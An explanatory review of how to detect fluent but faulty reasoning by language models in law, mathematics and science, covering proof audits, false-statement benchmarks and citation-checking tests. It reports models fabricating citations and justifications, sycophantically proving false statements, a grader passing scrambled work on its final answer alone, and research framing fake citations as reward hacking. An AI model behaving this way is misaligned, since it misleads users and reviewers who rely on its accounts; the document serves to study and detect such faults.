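# Detecting Fluent but Faulty AI Reasoning in Law, Science and Education

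## What it means for a fluent argument to be wrong

Large language models are computer programs that write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People now ask these programs for legal memos, derivations, literature reviews and worked solutions for students. Most of what the programs produce is argument, which uses some claims to support another. Some of these arguments read well but are wrong because a premise is false, a step does not follow, or a real source does not say what the text cites it for. Catching these errors takes a verifier, which is any tool, model or procedure that accepts or flags a claim, a step or a whole argument.

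A short argument for reducing 16/64 shows most of the difficulty. The numerator and denominator each contain a 6, so the sixes cancel, leaving 1/4.

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. You can cancel only a common factor, and the 6 here is just a digit. Cancelling the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38.

### How a model writes

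Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it toward answers that people find helpful. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that in pretraining a model learns to imitate examples of fluent language that aren't labeled true or false. Larger models make fewer mistakes in spelling and matching brackets because these follow patterns. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has to give one will often write a fluent sentence with the wrong date.

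Fluent technical prose used to be some evidence of a careful, informed author, because writing it takes a person effort and usually some knowledge of the field. A language model writes fluently whether its answer is good or bad, so fluency doesn't help readers tell sound arguments from faulty ones. Post-training can make this worse. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that it also induces sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Someone who proposes cancelling the threes in 13/34 and asks for feedback may get a well-written reply that endorses the mistake.

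Many models now write out a reasoning trace, the steps on the way to an answer. They produce it token by token, like everything else, and each step joins the text from which the model predicts the next. Writing out the steps improves the odds of a right answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked for the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3, told to give only the number, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, went through the word letter by letter and got 1. A trace also gives a checker something to read, but someone still has to read it, because a trace can contain faulty reasoning such as "cancel the sixes".

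### Valid, sound, supported, faithful

A step or argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. We can test a step by trying the same move in other cases. If it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, it is invalid. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The digit trick becomes valid if we add the premise "striking out a digit that top and bottom share never changes a fraction's value", because 1/4 then follows for both 16/64 and 13/34. The argument is still unsound, since the mistake has moved from the step to the new premise, which is false. If the writer presents that premise as common knowledge, with no proof or source, it is a smuggled premise, and a reader who checks only whether each step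 follows will accept it. The sound way to reduce 16/64 to 1/4 is to divide top and bottom by 16.

Hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that its stated source does not support. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws this distinction, separating errors that conflict with facts about the world from those that conflict with the material or instructions the user supplied. "13/34 = 1/4" and an invented court case are both errors about the world. Citing a textbook for the digit rule, when the textbook teaches only common factors, is an error about a source. The citation lacks source support, which requires the source to state the claim or justify it in the case at hand.

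Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer. It is separate from soundness. Suppose a model's trace simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. If the model recalled the answer from training and wrote the cancellation around it, the trace is unfaithful. If the model really did cancel the digits, the same trace is faithful, but the step is still invalid. The model could also recall the answer and write a correct division by 16 around it, which would be sound but unfaithful. That trace is good enough for someone who only needs the argument. Someone who wants to predict what the model will do with 13/34 needs to know how it actually reached 1/4, which requires experiments on the model as well as reading the trace.

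The research literature uses "faithfulness" for two ideas, which causes confusion. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) separates "process faithfulness", the sense used here, from "context faithfulness", which means that the supplied documents support or validly imply each step. A step can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other.

### Right answers from bad steps

In fractions like 16/64, the last digit of the top is the first digit of the bottom. There are 720 such fractions, excluding those with zeros and trivial cases such as 11/11. Cancelling the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. The method would get full marks on a test made up of those four.

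A more varied test would expose the trick almost at once, so checking answers is still useful. Over many cases, it can refute a method or build confidence in one. But it can't show that a particular argument is sound, because an argument can reach the right answer through steps that prove nothing. The reader of a legal memo or a new derivation also usually has no answer key.

Language models produce arguments of this kind. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (Liu, Sanyal and colleagues, 2023) has a separate category for wrong reasoning with a right answer. In one example, a model was told that an analyst ran into an attendant "who kept raising his voice", and was asked whose voice it was. The model correctly chose the attendant, but its reason was that "his" indicates a male person, which doesn't distinguish between the two. With Mistral 7B, a small model of the time,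 wrong reasoning led to right answers about as often as to wrong ones.

Results are more mixed for newer models on harder questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions by three frontier models to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately, relying on physicists, a debate between models, and a final ruling by the lead author. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error.

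That is almost one in six, but few of the errors were serious. Eight of the 24 were in exploratory work or were corrected before the end, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the conclusion. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of them reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, like someone who cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The question asked whether the resonance frequency in a model of a violin goes up or down when a mute is fitted to the bridge. The solution chose "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but because the mute adds mass.

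Other studies found much higher rates. Pham and colleagues studied questions that a model must answer from supplied passages, and found that 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported or badly inferred step still reached the right answer. They deliberately picked traces on which model judges disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes work by Ren and colleagues, who looked for right answers reached through illegitimate shortcuts. The rate of such answers rose from 2.2% on easy tests to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Their detector missed 39% of the cases that experts confirmed, so these figures are lower bounds.

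The 37% figure and the physics study's two solutions out of 154 probably differ so much because they count different things. Trying candidate answers until one fits can be an illegitimate shortcut even if every sentence in the solution is true, and Yeadon and colleagues were looking for false sentences. In both counts, the final answer does not reveal the problem.

A model asked to grade a solution's reasoning may check only the final answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a model grader that was given a solution with its steps scrambled. The grader solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and passed the solution.

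### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain why models give confident answers when they could say "I don't know" by comparing them to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing never lowers the score. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, earns more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed used this scoring, and developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores.

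Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave far more wrong answers.

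Their remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t)

Multiplying this by (1−t), which is positive, preserves its sign and gives p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t.

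With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2; the 2026 version has 3.) Suppose a model is 60% confident that 13/34 is 1/4. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering has an expected value of 0.6, so the model answers. Under the penalty, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Answering and abstaining tie at 75% confidence, and at 90% answering has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

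Applying the same penalty to the SimpleQA results reverses the ranking, with GPT-5-mini scoring −46.4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −209.8. This comparison is a little unfair because neither model knew about the penalty. Telling models about it helps only partly, since a confidence threshold works only as well as the model's estimate of its own confidence. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in the question for four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at a penalty of 3 all four still scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question.

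The arithmetic proves that guessing is the best strategy under these rules, but not that the scoring causes the guessing. Pretraining produces errors even without an exam. By the same group's analysis, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Naboulsi tested the incentive account on invented citations, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine and predictions registered in advance. Across twelve versions of openly available models, post-training was associated with a rise in fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate in post-trained models but not in the original pretrained ones. These results fit the account. But the account also predicted that fabrication would concentrate where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. Simple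 compliance with the request for citations would explain the other results. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

Even a perfect penalty would miss faulty reasoning that leads to a correct answer, because it scores only the answer. For example, a model that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes would still get full credit.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

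A verifier can pass a faulty item or flag a good one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The table compares two verifiers on 237 physics solutions from Yeadon and colleagues, of which 107 contained an error and 130 did not. The first verifier only compares the final answer with a correct key. The second, DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, read the solutions without a key. Its counts are calculated from published rates and may be off by one.

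| | Answer key only | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged | 83 | 104 |
| Faulty, passed | 24 | 3 |
| Good, flagged | 0 | 120 |
| Good, passed | 130 | 10 |
| Recall | 78% | 97% |
| False acceptance rate | 22% | 3% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 92% |
| Precision | 100% | 46% |

Recall is the share of faulty items that the verifier flags, which is 83 of 107 for the answer key. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the verifier passes as good, 24 of 107 for the answer key, so the two rates always add up to 100%. The false alarm rate is the share of good items that the verifier flags, which is 120 of 130 for DeepSeek. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, which is 104 of 224 for DeepSeek.

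The DeepSeek checker has the highest recall, at 97%, because it flags nearly everything. Flagging solutions at random would give a precision of about 45%, which is the base rate, the share of solutions that were faulty. If a smaller share were faulty, the same false alarm rate would make precision even lower.

The answer key looks excellent by comparison, raising no false alarms and catching more than three quarters of the faults. It missed only the 24 faulty solutions with a correct final answer. Its recall on those is zero, and testing more of them would not raise it.

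## Identifying the kind of fault

Answer keys miss some faults, and so do other checks. Looking up every citation in a legal memo will expose an invented case, but not a false statement of law made without a citation. Anyone choosing a check needs to know which faults to expect and which of them the check can catch.

Mathematics is a good place to study these faults, because experts can often point to the exact place where a proof fails.

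### The First Proof experiment

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less and had kept the answers off the internet. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when they gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, which were among the best public models of the time. They prompted the models for a rigorous and complete answer, written to the standards of the mathematical literature. Each question's author then wrote a short post-mortem on the best answers.

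ChatGPT answered two of the ten questions essentially correctly, and one of those answers improved on the human solution by needing less computation. On another question, it stated that it could not answer and gave a correct partial result. Most of the other answers looked like journal articles, with lemmas and theorems, but were wrong or had serious gaps.

### Eight kinds of fault

An invented source is a citation to something that does not exist. On a topology question from Andrew Blumberg, several runs cited nonexistent lemmas from a real paper, and one run made up an entire paper and credited it with the result. Searching for the title would expose the made-up paper, but a reader would have to open the real paper to discover that the lemmas are not there.

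A real source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. Martin Hairer had posted a note on his homepage with a very rough sketch of the proof his question asked for. ChatGPT cited the note as a detailed proof. The note exists and is about the right result, so only someone who reads it will notice the error.

A smuggled premise has no source to look up. "Courts have long held", with no court named, can introduce one in a legal memo.

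Silent replacement means answering an easier question without telling the reader. Paul Nelson asked whether a single function would work for a whole family of cases. Some answers picked a new function for each case, which is a much easier problem that mathematicians had already solved. Some of these answers admitted the change, which at least warns the reader. On Lauren Williams's question, models often replaced her polynomials with a related family that a published paper had already dealt with.

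Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid step. Shmuel Weinberger found proofs with another invalid step, which was to conclude that a certain number attached to a map must be zero because the map moves every point. His counterexample slides the whole number line along, which moves every point, but the number is −1.

In some arguments, each step holds locally, but nobody has shown that the steps fit together. Mohammed Abouzaid asked whether one can always smooth a certain kind of surface made of flat faces. The best answers correctly showed how to smooth it near each corner, then claimed to join these local smoothings together. In one of them, smoothing the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the method for the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid thought the proofs could be repaired with a lot of calculation.

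An internal contradiction is a pair of claims in the same text that cannot both be true. A proof might assume that n is odd on page one and treat n/2 as a whole number on page three. A careful reader can catch this without knowing the subject, although deciding which claim to drop may take an expert.

The last fault is accepting a false premise in the user's question, such as a request to prove that 13/34 equals 1/4.

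### One false premise in Hairer's question

Hairer's question shows that a small error is enough to make reasoning faulty. It concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, a probability distribution over random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. The question is whether adding the same smooth function to every field gives a distribution equivalent to the original, meaning that both give probability zero to exactly the same events.

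The answer is no. Hairer and Jacopo Peroni proved that the two distributions are mutually singular, which means that some event has probability 1 under one of them and 0 under the other. In some runs, the model argued for yes, in effect as follows:

1. The Φ⁴₃ measure is equivalent to the Gaussian free field, a simpler distribution that describes a field without interactions.
2. Shifting the Gaussian free field by a smooth function gives an equivalent distribution.
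3. Shifting two equivalent distributions by the same function leaves them equivalent to each other.
4. The Φ⁴₃ measure is therefore equivalent to the free field, which is equivalent to the shifted free field, which is equivalent to the shifted Φ⁴₃ measure.

The argument is valid, and claims 2 and 3 are true, but claim 1 is false because the two distributions are mutually singular in three dimensions. The corresponding claim in two dimensions is true, which makes the three-dimensional version easy to mistake for background knowledge.

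To find this fault, the reader has to stop at claim 1 and ask how anyone knows it. Checking that each line follows from the ones before won't expose the fault, and neither will checking the citations if claim 1 has none.

### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) looked for this fault in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. They gave the questions from Hairer, Nelson and Blumberg to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, and collected eight proofs, none of which was correct. One run on Hairer's question introduced claim 1 as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no proof or source. All three runs on that question reached the same wrong answer, so comparing repeated answers would not have revealed the error.

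A manual reading found at least one smuggled premise in each of the eight proofs. An automated check extracted 22 citations, matched 16 to online records and left six unresolved. The audit did not confirm any citation as invented, but this is weak evidence that they are all real, because the check accepted a shared surname as a match. It matched one reference to an unrelated paper on gravitational waves.

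Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a tool for finding smuggled premises. It searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then passes each sentence containing one, with some surrounding text, to a second model. That model checks whether the sentence makes a substantial claim that the argument depends on but the nearby text doesn't support.

The tool caught a smuggled premise in four of the eight proofs, a recall of 50%. The four it missed used none of the telltale phrases. One of them applied a real theorem about an integral to a modified version that the theorem does not cover, and the modification was the point of the question. A list of phrases cannot catch that error, because finding it requires someone to compare the theorem's conditions with the case at hand.

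All five of the tool's confirmed flags were correct, a precision of 100%, but any proof it flagged had to be faulty because every proof in the sample was. The audit therefore could not measure the false alarm rate on sound proofs, which also contain many "well-known" results.

This very small study covers eight proofs of three questions, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose because the post-mortems had already reported these faults there. A single reader decided what counted as a smuggled premise, and the model was not a frontier one. The audit shows that a proof can fail this way while its citations look fine, but not how often current frontier models produce such proofs.

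Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also argue that retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read before it answers) would not have prevented these failures, because a model given the right papers can still make claims without citing the papers. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Later rounds of First Proof

In the first round, anyone could try the questions in any way they liked. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, for example, included some answers that people had picked from several attempts. For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran four systems themselves on ten new questions. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that seven of the ten questions received a passing solution from at least one system.

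The referees repeatedly saw meticulous detail in the routine parts of a proof and very little at the hardest step, where the text might appeal to "standard arguments". One rejected solution tried to prove the wrong answer and spent most of its length verifying a condition it didn't need. The amount of detail is therefore a poor guide to which steps are sound. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, similarly tried three ways of using models on a problem in economic theory and found that the most finished-looking output had been checked the least. This is a single example, and nobody has verified its mathematics.

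In 12 of the 39 solutions, referees flagged at least one citation that was wrong, did not support the claim, or was invented. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a question about Möbius bands was essentially correct even though it credited a smooth construction to a paper whose construction is not fully smooth. A rejected solution to another question relied on a lemma that it attributed to the literature. Referees could not find the lemma in the cited sources and built a counterexample to it. Either reading the sources or testing the lemma would have exposed the problem.

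All this took a lot of expert time. Abouzaid told Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The best systems had improved a great deal by the third round, in October 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new questions. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

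Citations improved less. Referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct proofs had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil's citations were adequate in seven of ten solutions. Someone checking work from the strongest systems can now expect to find correct proofs with unreliable references, and cannot infer the quality of either from the other.

This round also took points off for wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted nothing on five questions and got three of the other five right, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

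### Proofs of false statements

The First Proof questions came from experts who knew the answers, but ordinary users often ask for proofs of false statements. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this situation with 501 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, each altered to be false but plausible. A model drafted the alterations using the official or a trusted solution, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised them.

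Some alterations are tiny. In one original problem, the task is to prove that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and in the altered version it is to prove that the polynomial has none. In another, the task is to find all functions that satisfy an equation, and in the altered version it is to show that a nonzero solution exists, although none does.

GPT-5 did best of the eleven models but still offered proofs of 28.5% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.1%. Most models did this more often on problems they could not solve. On proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false statement 20.8% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% of the time when it could not. A user who asks for help with a problem at the edge of the model's ability is therefore more likely to get a false proof.

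Petrov and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy. As evidence, they report that when they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried 97.7% of the time. This shows that the model will argue for whichever side the user requests, but not that it could tell which side was right. On the harder problems, it may well have been unable to.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 was told to check the statement before trying to prove it, its rate fell by 34.4 percentage points, to about 36%. Training Qwen3-4B on examples of good behaviour lowered its rate much less, from 55.5% to 50.9%.

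The best newer models perform much better. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run a regularly updated test called BrokenArXiv, which now uses research claims that a recent paper has refuted. In 168 responses on the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

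The two tests are not directly comparable. BrokenArXiv uses different statements, and its prompt to "try to prove" them makes it easier for the model to admit failure. It also gives partial credit. A response earns three points for pointing out that the statement is false, two for admitting that the proof is incomplete or openly changing the statement, one for changing it silently, and none for claiming to prove it. Silent changes include adding an assumption and calling it "standard", so a false premise in the question can lead to a silent replacement in the answer.

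A program that always gave up would score 66.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October edition, and no model with downloadable weights scored above 66.7%. So GPT-6 Astra's record is no reason to trust another model.

A high score on this kind of test can also mislead. *Euston* (2026) points out that if every statement in a test is false, a model that always answers "false" gets full marks. A fair test needs true statements as well. Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original problems, and GPT-5 solved 58.3% of them.

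### Matching the check to the fault

Even a very strong check can miss a fault outside its scope. A proof assistant such as Lean mechanically checks every step of a formal proof, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the original problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, 42% of which came with complete Lean proofs. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. If one did not match, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement.

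The table matches each fault to checks that can catch it and checks that can miss it entirely. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried two of these checks, the citation lookup and the premise audit. The other entries follow from what each check examines, so "can catch" does not imply high recall.

| Fault | Checks that can catch it | Checks that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Looking up the cited work, and the exact lemma or page within it | Checking only whether each step follows |
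| Real source that does not support the claim | Reading the cited passage, including its conditions, against the claim | Confirming that the source exists |
| Smuggled premise | Listing every claim the conclusion needs and demanding a proof or source for each; a proof assistant, if nobody enters the premise as an assumption | Checking citations; checking only whether each step follows; comparing repeated answers that share the premise |
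| Silent replacement of the question | Comparing the statement proved with the question asked, word by word | Checking the steps; a proof assistant working on the replacement |
| Invalid step | Trying the same move on a simple case; a proof assistant | Checking citations; an answer key, when the final answer is right |
| Steps that hold locally but are never shown to fit together | Reading the whole argument for the places where its parts meet; a complete formal proof | Checking each step on its own |
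| Internal contradiction | Comparing claims across the whole text; a solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true together | Checking citations; reading one passage at a time |
| False premise in the question | Trying to disprove the statement first; checking the premise against an outside source | Checking only whether the answer follows from the question |

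## Checking that a source exists and supports the claim

A database lookup usually exposes an invented source within seconds, but checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer.

### From claim to source

The checker picks out each claim that matters, traces its citation to the source, reads the cited passage, and decides whether it supports the claim for the facts, jurisdiction and date at issue.

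Most statements in a long answer don't need to be checked this way. For legal text, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose treating a claim as consequential if changing its truth would plausibly change what the user does. "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, but "Deadlines vary, so check the local rules" is not. For text written for lawyers, the test is whether the statement would need authority in a memo. Consequential claims without citations also need checking, since they may be smuggled premises.

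One sentence can contain several claims. "The court upheld the fine in 2019 because the notice was late" gives an outcome, a date and a reason, and a source might support only two of them. Some citations also serve purposes other than support. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, sorted the citations in two collections of US court opinions and briefs and found that about 70% backed a legal rule. The others recorded the history of a case or pointed to background, comparisons or contrary authority. A checker that tests every citation for support will raise a false alarm when one is introduced by "but see".

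Extracting claims by hand is slow. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers on research papers. A model can extract claims faster, but any claim it misses goes unchecked, so its recall on this step needs measuring too.

Resolving a citation means checking that all its parts agree. In "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)", 997 is a volume of the Federal Reporter's second series, 762 is the decision's first page, and 767 is the page that should support the claim. The brackets give the court and year. Looking up the numbers alone is not enough. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The numbers are real, but they belong to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

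For the last step, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) has useful rules, written for a model that compares medical claims with quotations from clinical guidelines. The quotation is the only evidence, so the checker can't fill gaps from its own knowledge. The user's question counts only as context. It can establish that the patient is pregnant, for example, but not that a drug is safe in pregnancy. If the quotation contradicts any part of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted", even if it supports the rest. When two verdicts fit equally well, the checker picks the one that gives the claim less credit.

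It also helps to check separately whether a source is on topic and whether it supports the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged both. Their relevance judgments differed most often when a source was on topic but factually wrong.

### The wrong appeal deadline

Taranukhin and Shwartz give an example in which a source passes every check except whether it supports the claim. A user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, and the user asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The AI answers yes, citing Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

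The rule exists and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil appeals. But under Rule 4(a)(1)(B), the deadline is 60 days when the United States or a federal agency is a party. The Department is a federal agency, so the user has until June 30. Someone who read the wrong answer on June 10 might abandon an appeal they still had almost three weeks to file.

The cited rule supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". A checker that compares only the first statement with the rule will pass the answer. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company, so the checker needs the facts of the case as well as the text of the rule.

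Taranukhin and Shwartz call the missing relation legal warrant. An authority warrants a claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in the legal context, is current on the date of analysis, and has the status the answer gives it. They write this as W(c, a, k), where c is the claim, a the authority and k the context, including the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. Replacing the Department with a private company changes only k, but it turns a failure into a pass.

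They list eight ways for a legal answer to fail. Most of the examples below come from their paper.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, rule or quotation does not exist | Filing cases that ChatGPT invented, as lawyers did in *Mata v. Avianca* |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | Citing a rule that sets a bankruptcy appeal deadline as proof that a court has no power to hear a late appeal |
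| Authority status | The answer presents weak authority as binding | Treating a dissent as the court's ruling |
| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court | Offering a California trial order as binding in a British Columbia housing dispute |
| Time | The law has changed or is not yet in force | Applying the abortion test from *Casey* after *Dobbs* overruled it |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case or who has the burden of proof | Applying a trial rule to an appeal |
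| False premise | The answer accepts a mistake in the question | Explaining why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, when she joined the majority |
| Overreach | The answer is confident without the necessary facts or authority | Giving a tenant a 30-day deadline without asking where they live |

Refusing to answer avoids all eight but is little help to someone with a deadline. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore grade the response separately, according to whether the system should answer, narrow the claim, ask for a fact, warn, correct a premise or abstain. In the appeal example, a good response gives both periods and explains which one applies to a federal agency.

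Their pilot had six questions with three answers each, yielding 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. They wrote all 18 answers by hand and made sure every source was real and on topic. The pilot shows that their labels can distinguish a source that supports the claim from one that merely exists. It can't show how often models make these mistakes, because no model wrote the answers.

Taranukhin and Shwartz answer the objection that law is too contested for such labels by arguing that "unsettled" can be a label too, and that a model should get credit for reporting a conflict between authorities. The expert time required is a harder problem. They estimate 125 to 250 hours for a test of 250 questions, and warn that difficult items may take longer. They also concede that the extra work would be less urgent if warrant records rarely changed how systems rank or which faults are found.

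### Planted errors in real briefs

Liu and colleagues measured how well models find bad citations. Their test, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and half of these contain planted errors. In the other 300, older models state what a case decided. The researchers checked these statements by hand and found that 42 were right.

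GPT-5 took the test as an agent, choosing its own actions one at a time. It could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and then open and search the opinions it found. The table gives its recall on each of the five error types.

| Error type | Example of a planted error | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | A citation to "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" | 100% |
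| Mismatched case name | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, with the same volume and page | 100% |
| Misquotation | "Falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented content | The legal basis of a ruling changes from the D.C. Revitalization Act to the Eighth Amendment | 83.2% |
| Wrong page reference | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8% |

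Overall recall was 84.4%, against 58.2% without the tools. Precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten flagged passages were not errors. The F1 score, 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, was 55.0%. Real briefs probably have fewer errors than this test, where half the excerpts contain one, so precision in practice could be even lower. The agent's alarms also caught more than ten citation mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

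Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got the best F1 score, 68.8%, running on Opus 4.8. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall 62.8%, so it missed 37% of the errors, while GPT-5 missed 16%. GPT-5's result is arguably better for a brief where a missed error could lead to sanctions, as long as someone has time to review the false alarms.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt has only two citations. It hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, sometimes because it kept repeating a failed search. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations. At the test's average of 15.3 steps for about 3.5 citations, it would take more than 4,000 steps.

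Gaps in the database also lead models to flag correct citations as false. The test contains 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 used other sources to confirm 40 of the citations it did not flag, for instance by finding another document that cited the same case. A failed lookup is a reason to try another database before calling a citation invented.

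### Invented citations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1

Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer citations. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked over 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

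These figures count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names, so they leave out real cases that don't support the claim. Newer models in the study also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. Obscure cases are harder to check, and free databases are more likely to lack them.

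The newest model in the experiment is GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025. The experiment is good evidence that the rate didn't fall steadily up to then, but it doesn't show what the rate is for the GPT-6 models.

### Missing the fault with the page in hand

Liu and colleagues attribute GPT-5's poor recall on page references partly to limited access. Many page numbers are available only in commercial databases, and about 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Verma avoided this problem by giving models the text of the cited page. He tested fourteen model configurations on real citations, some of which he had altered to point to a different case or another page of the same case.

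The models caught 93–100% of the citations that Verma had switched to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Access therefore doesn't fully explain the errors. Verma's explanation is that models accept a page because it is on the right topic. Another page of the same case has the same parties, dispute and vocabulary, so it looks less out of place than a page from an unrelated case.

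In one example, a court opinion quoted a case for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371, a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence about context, which it attributed to that page. About two-thirds of GPT-5's misses included an invented justification like this. Anyone checking the model's verdict should therefore search the page for the words the model attributes to it.

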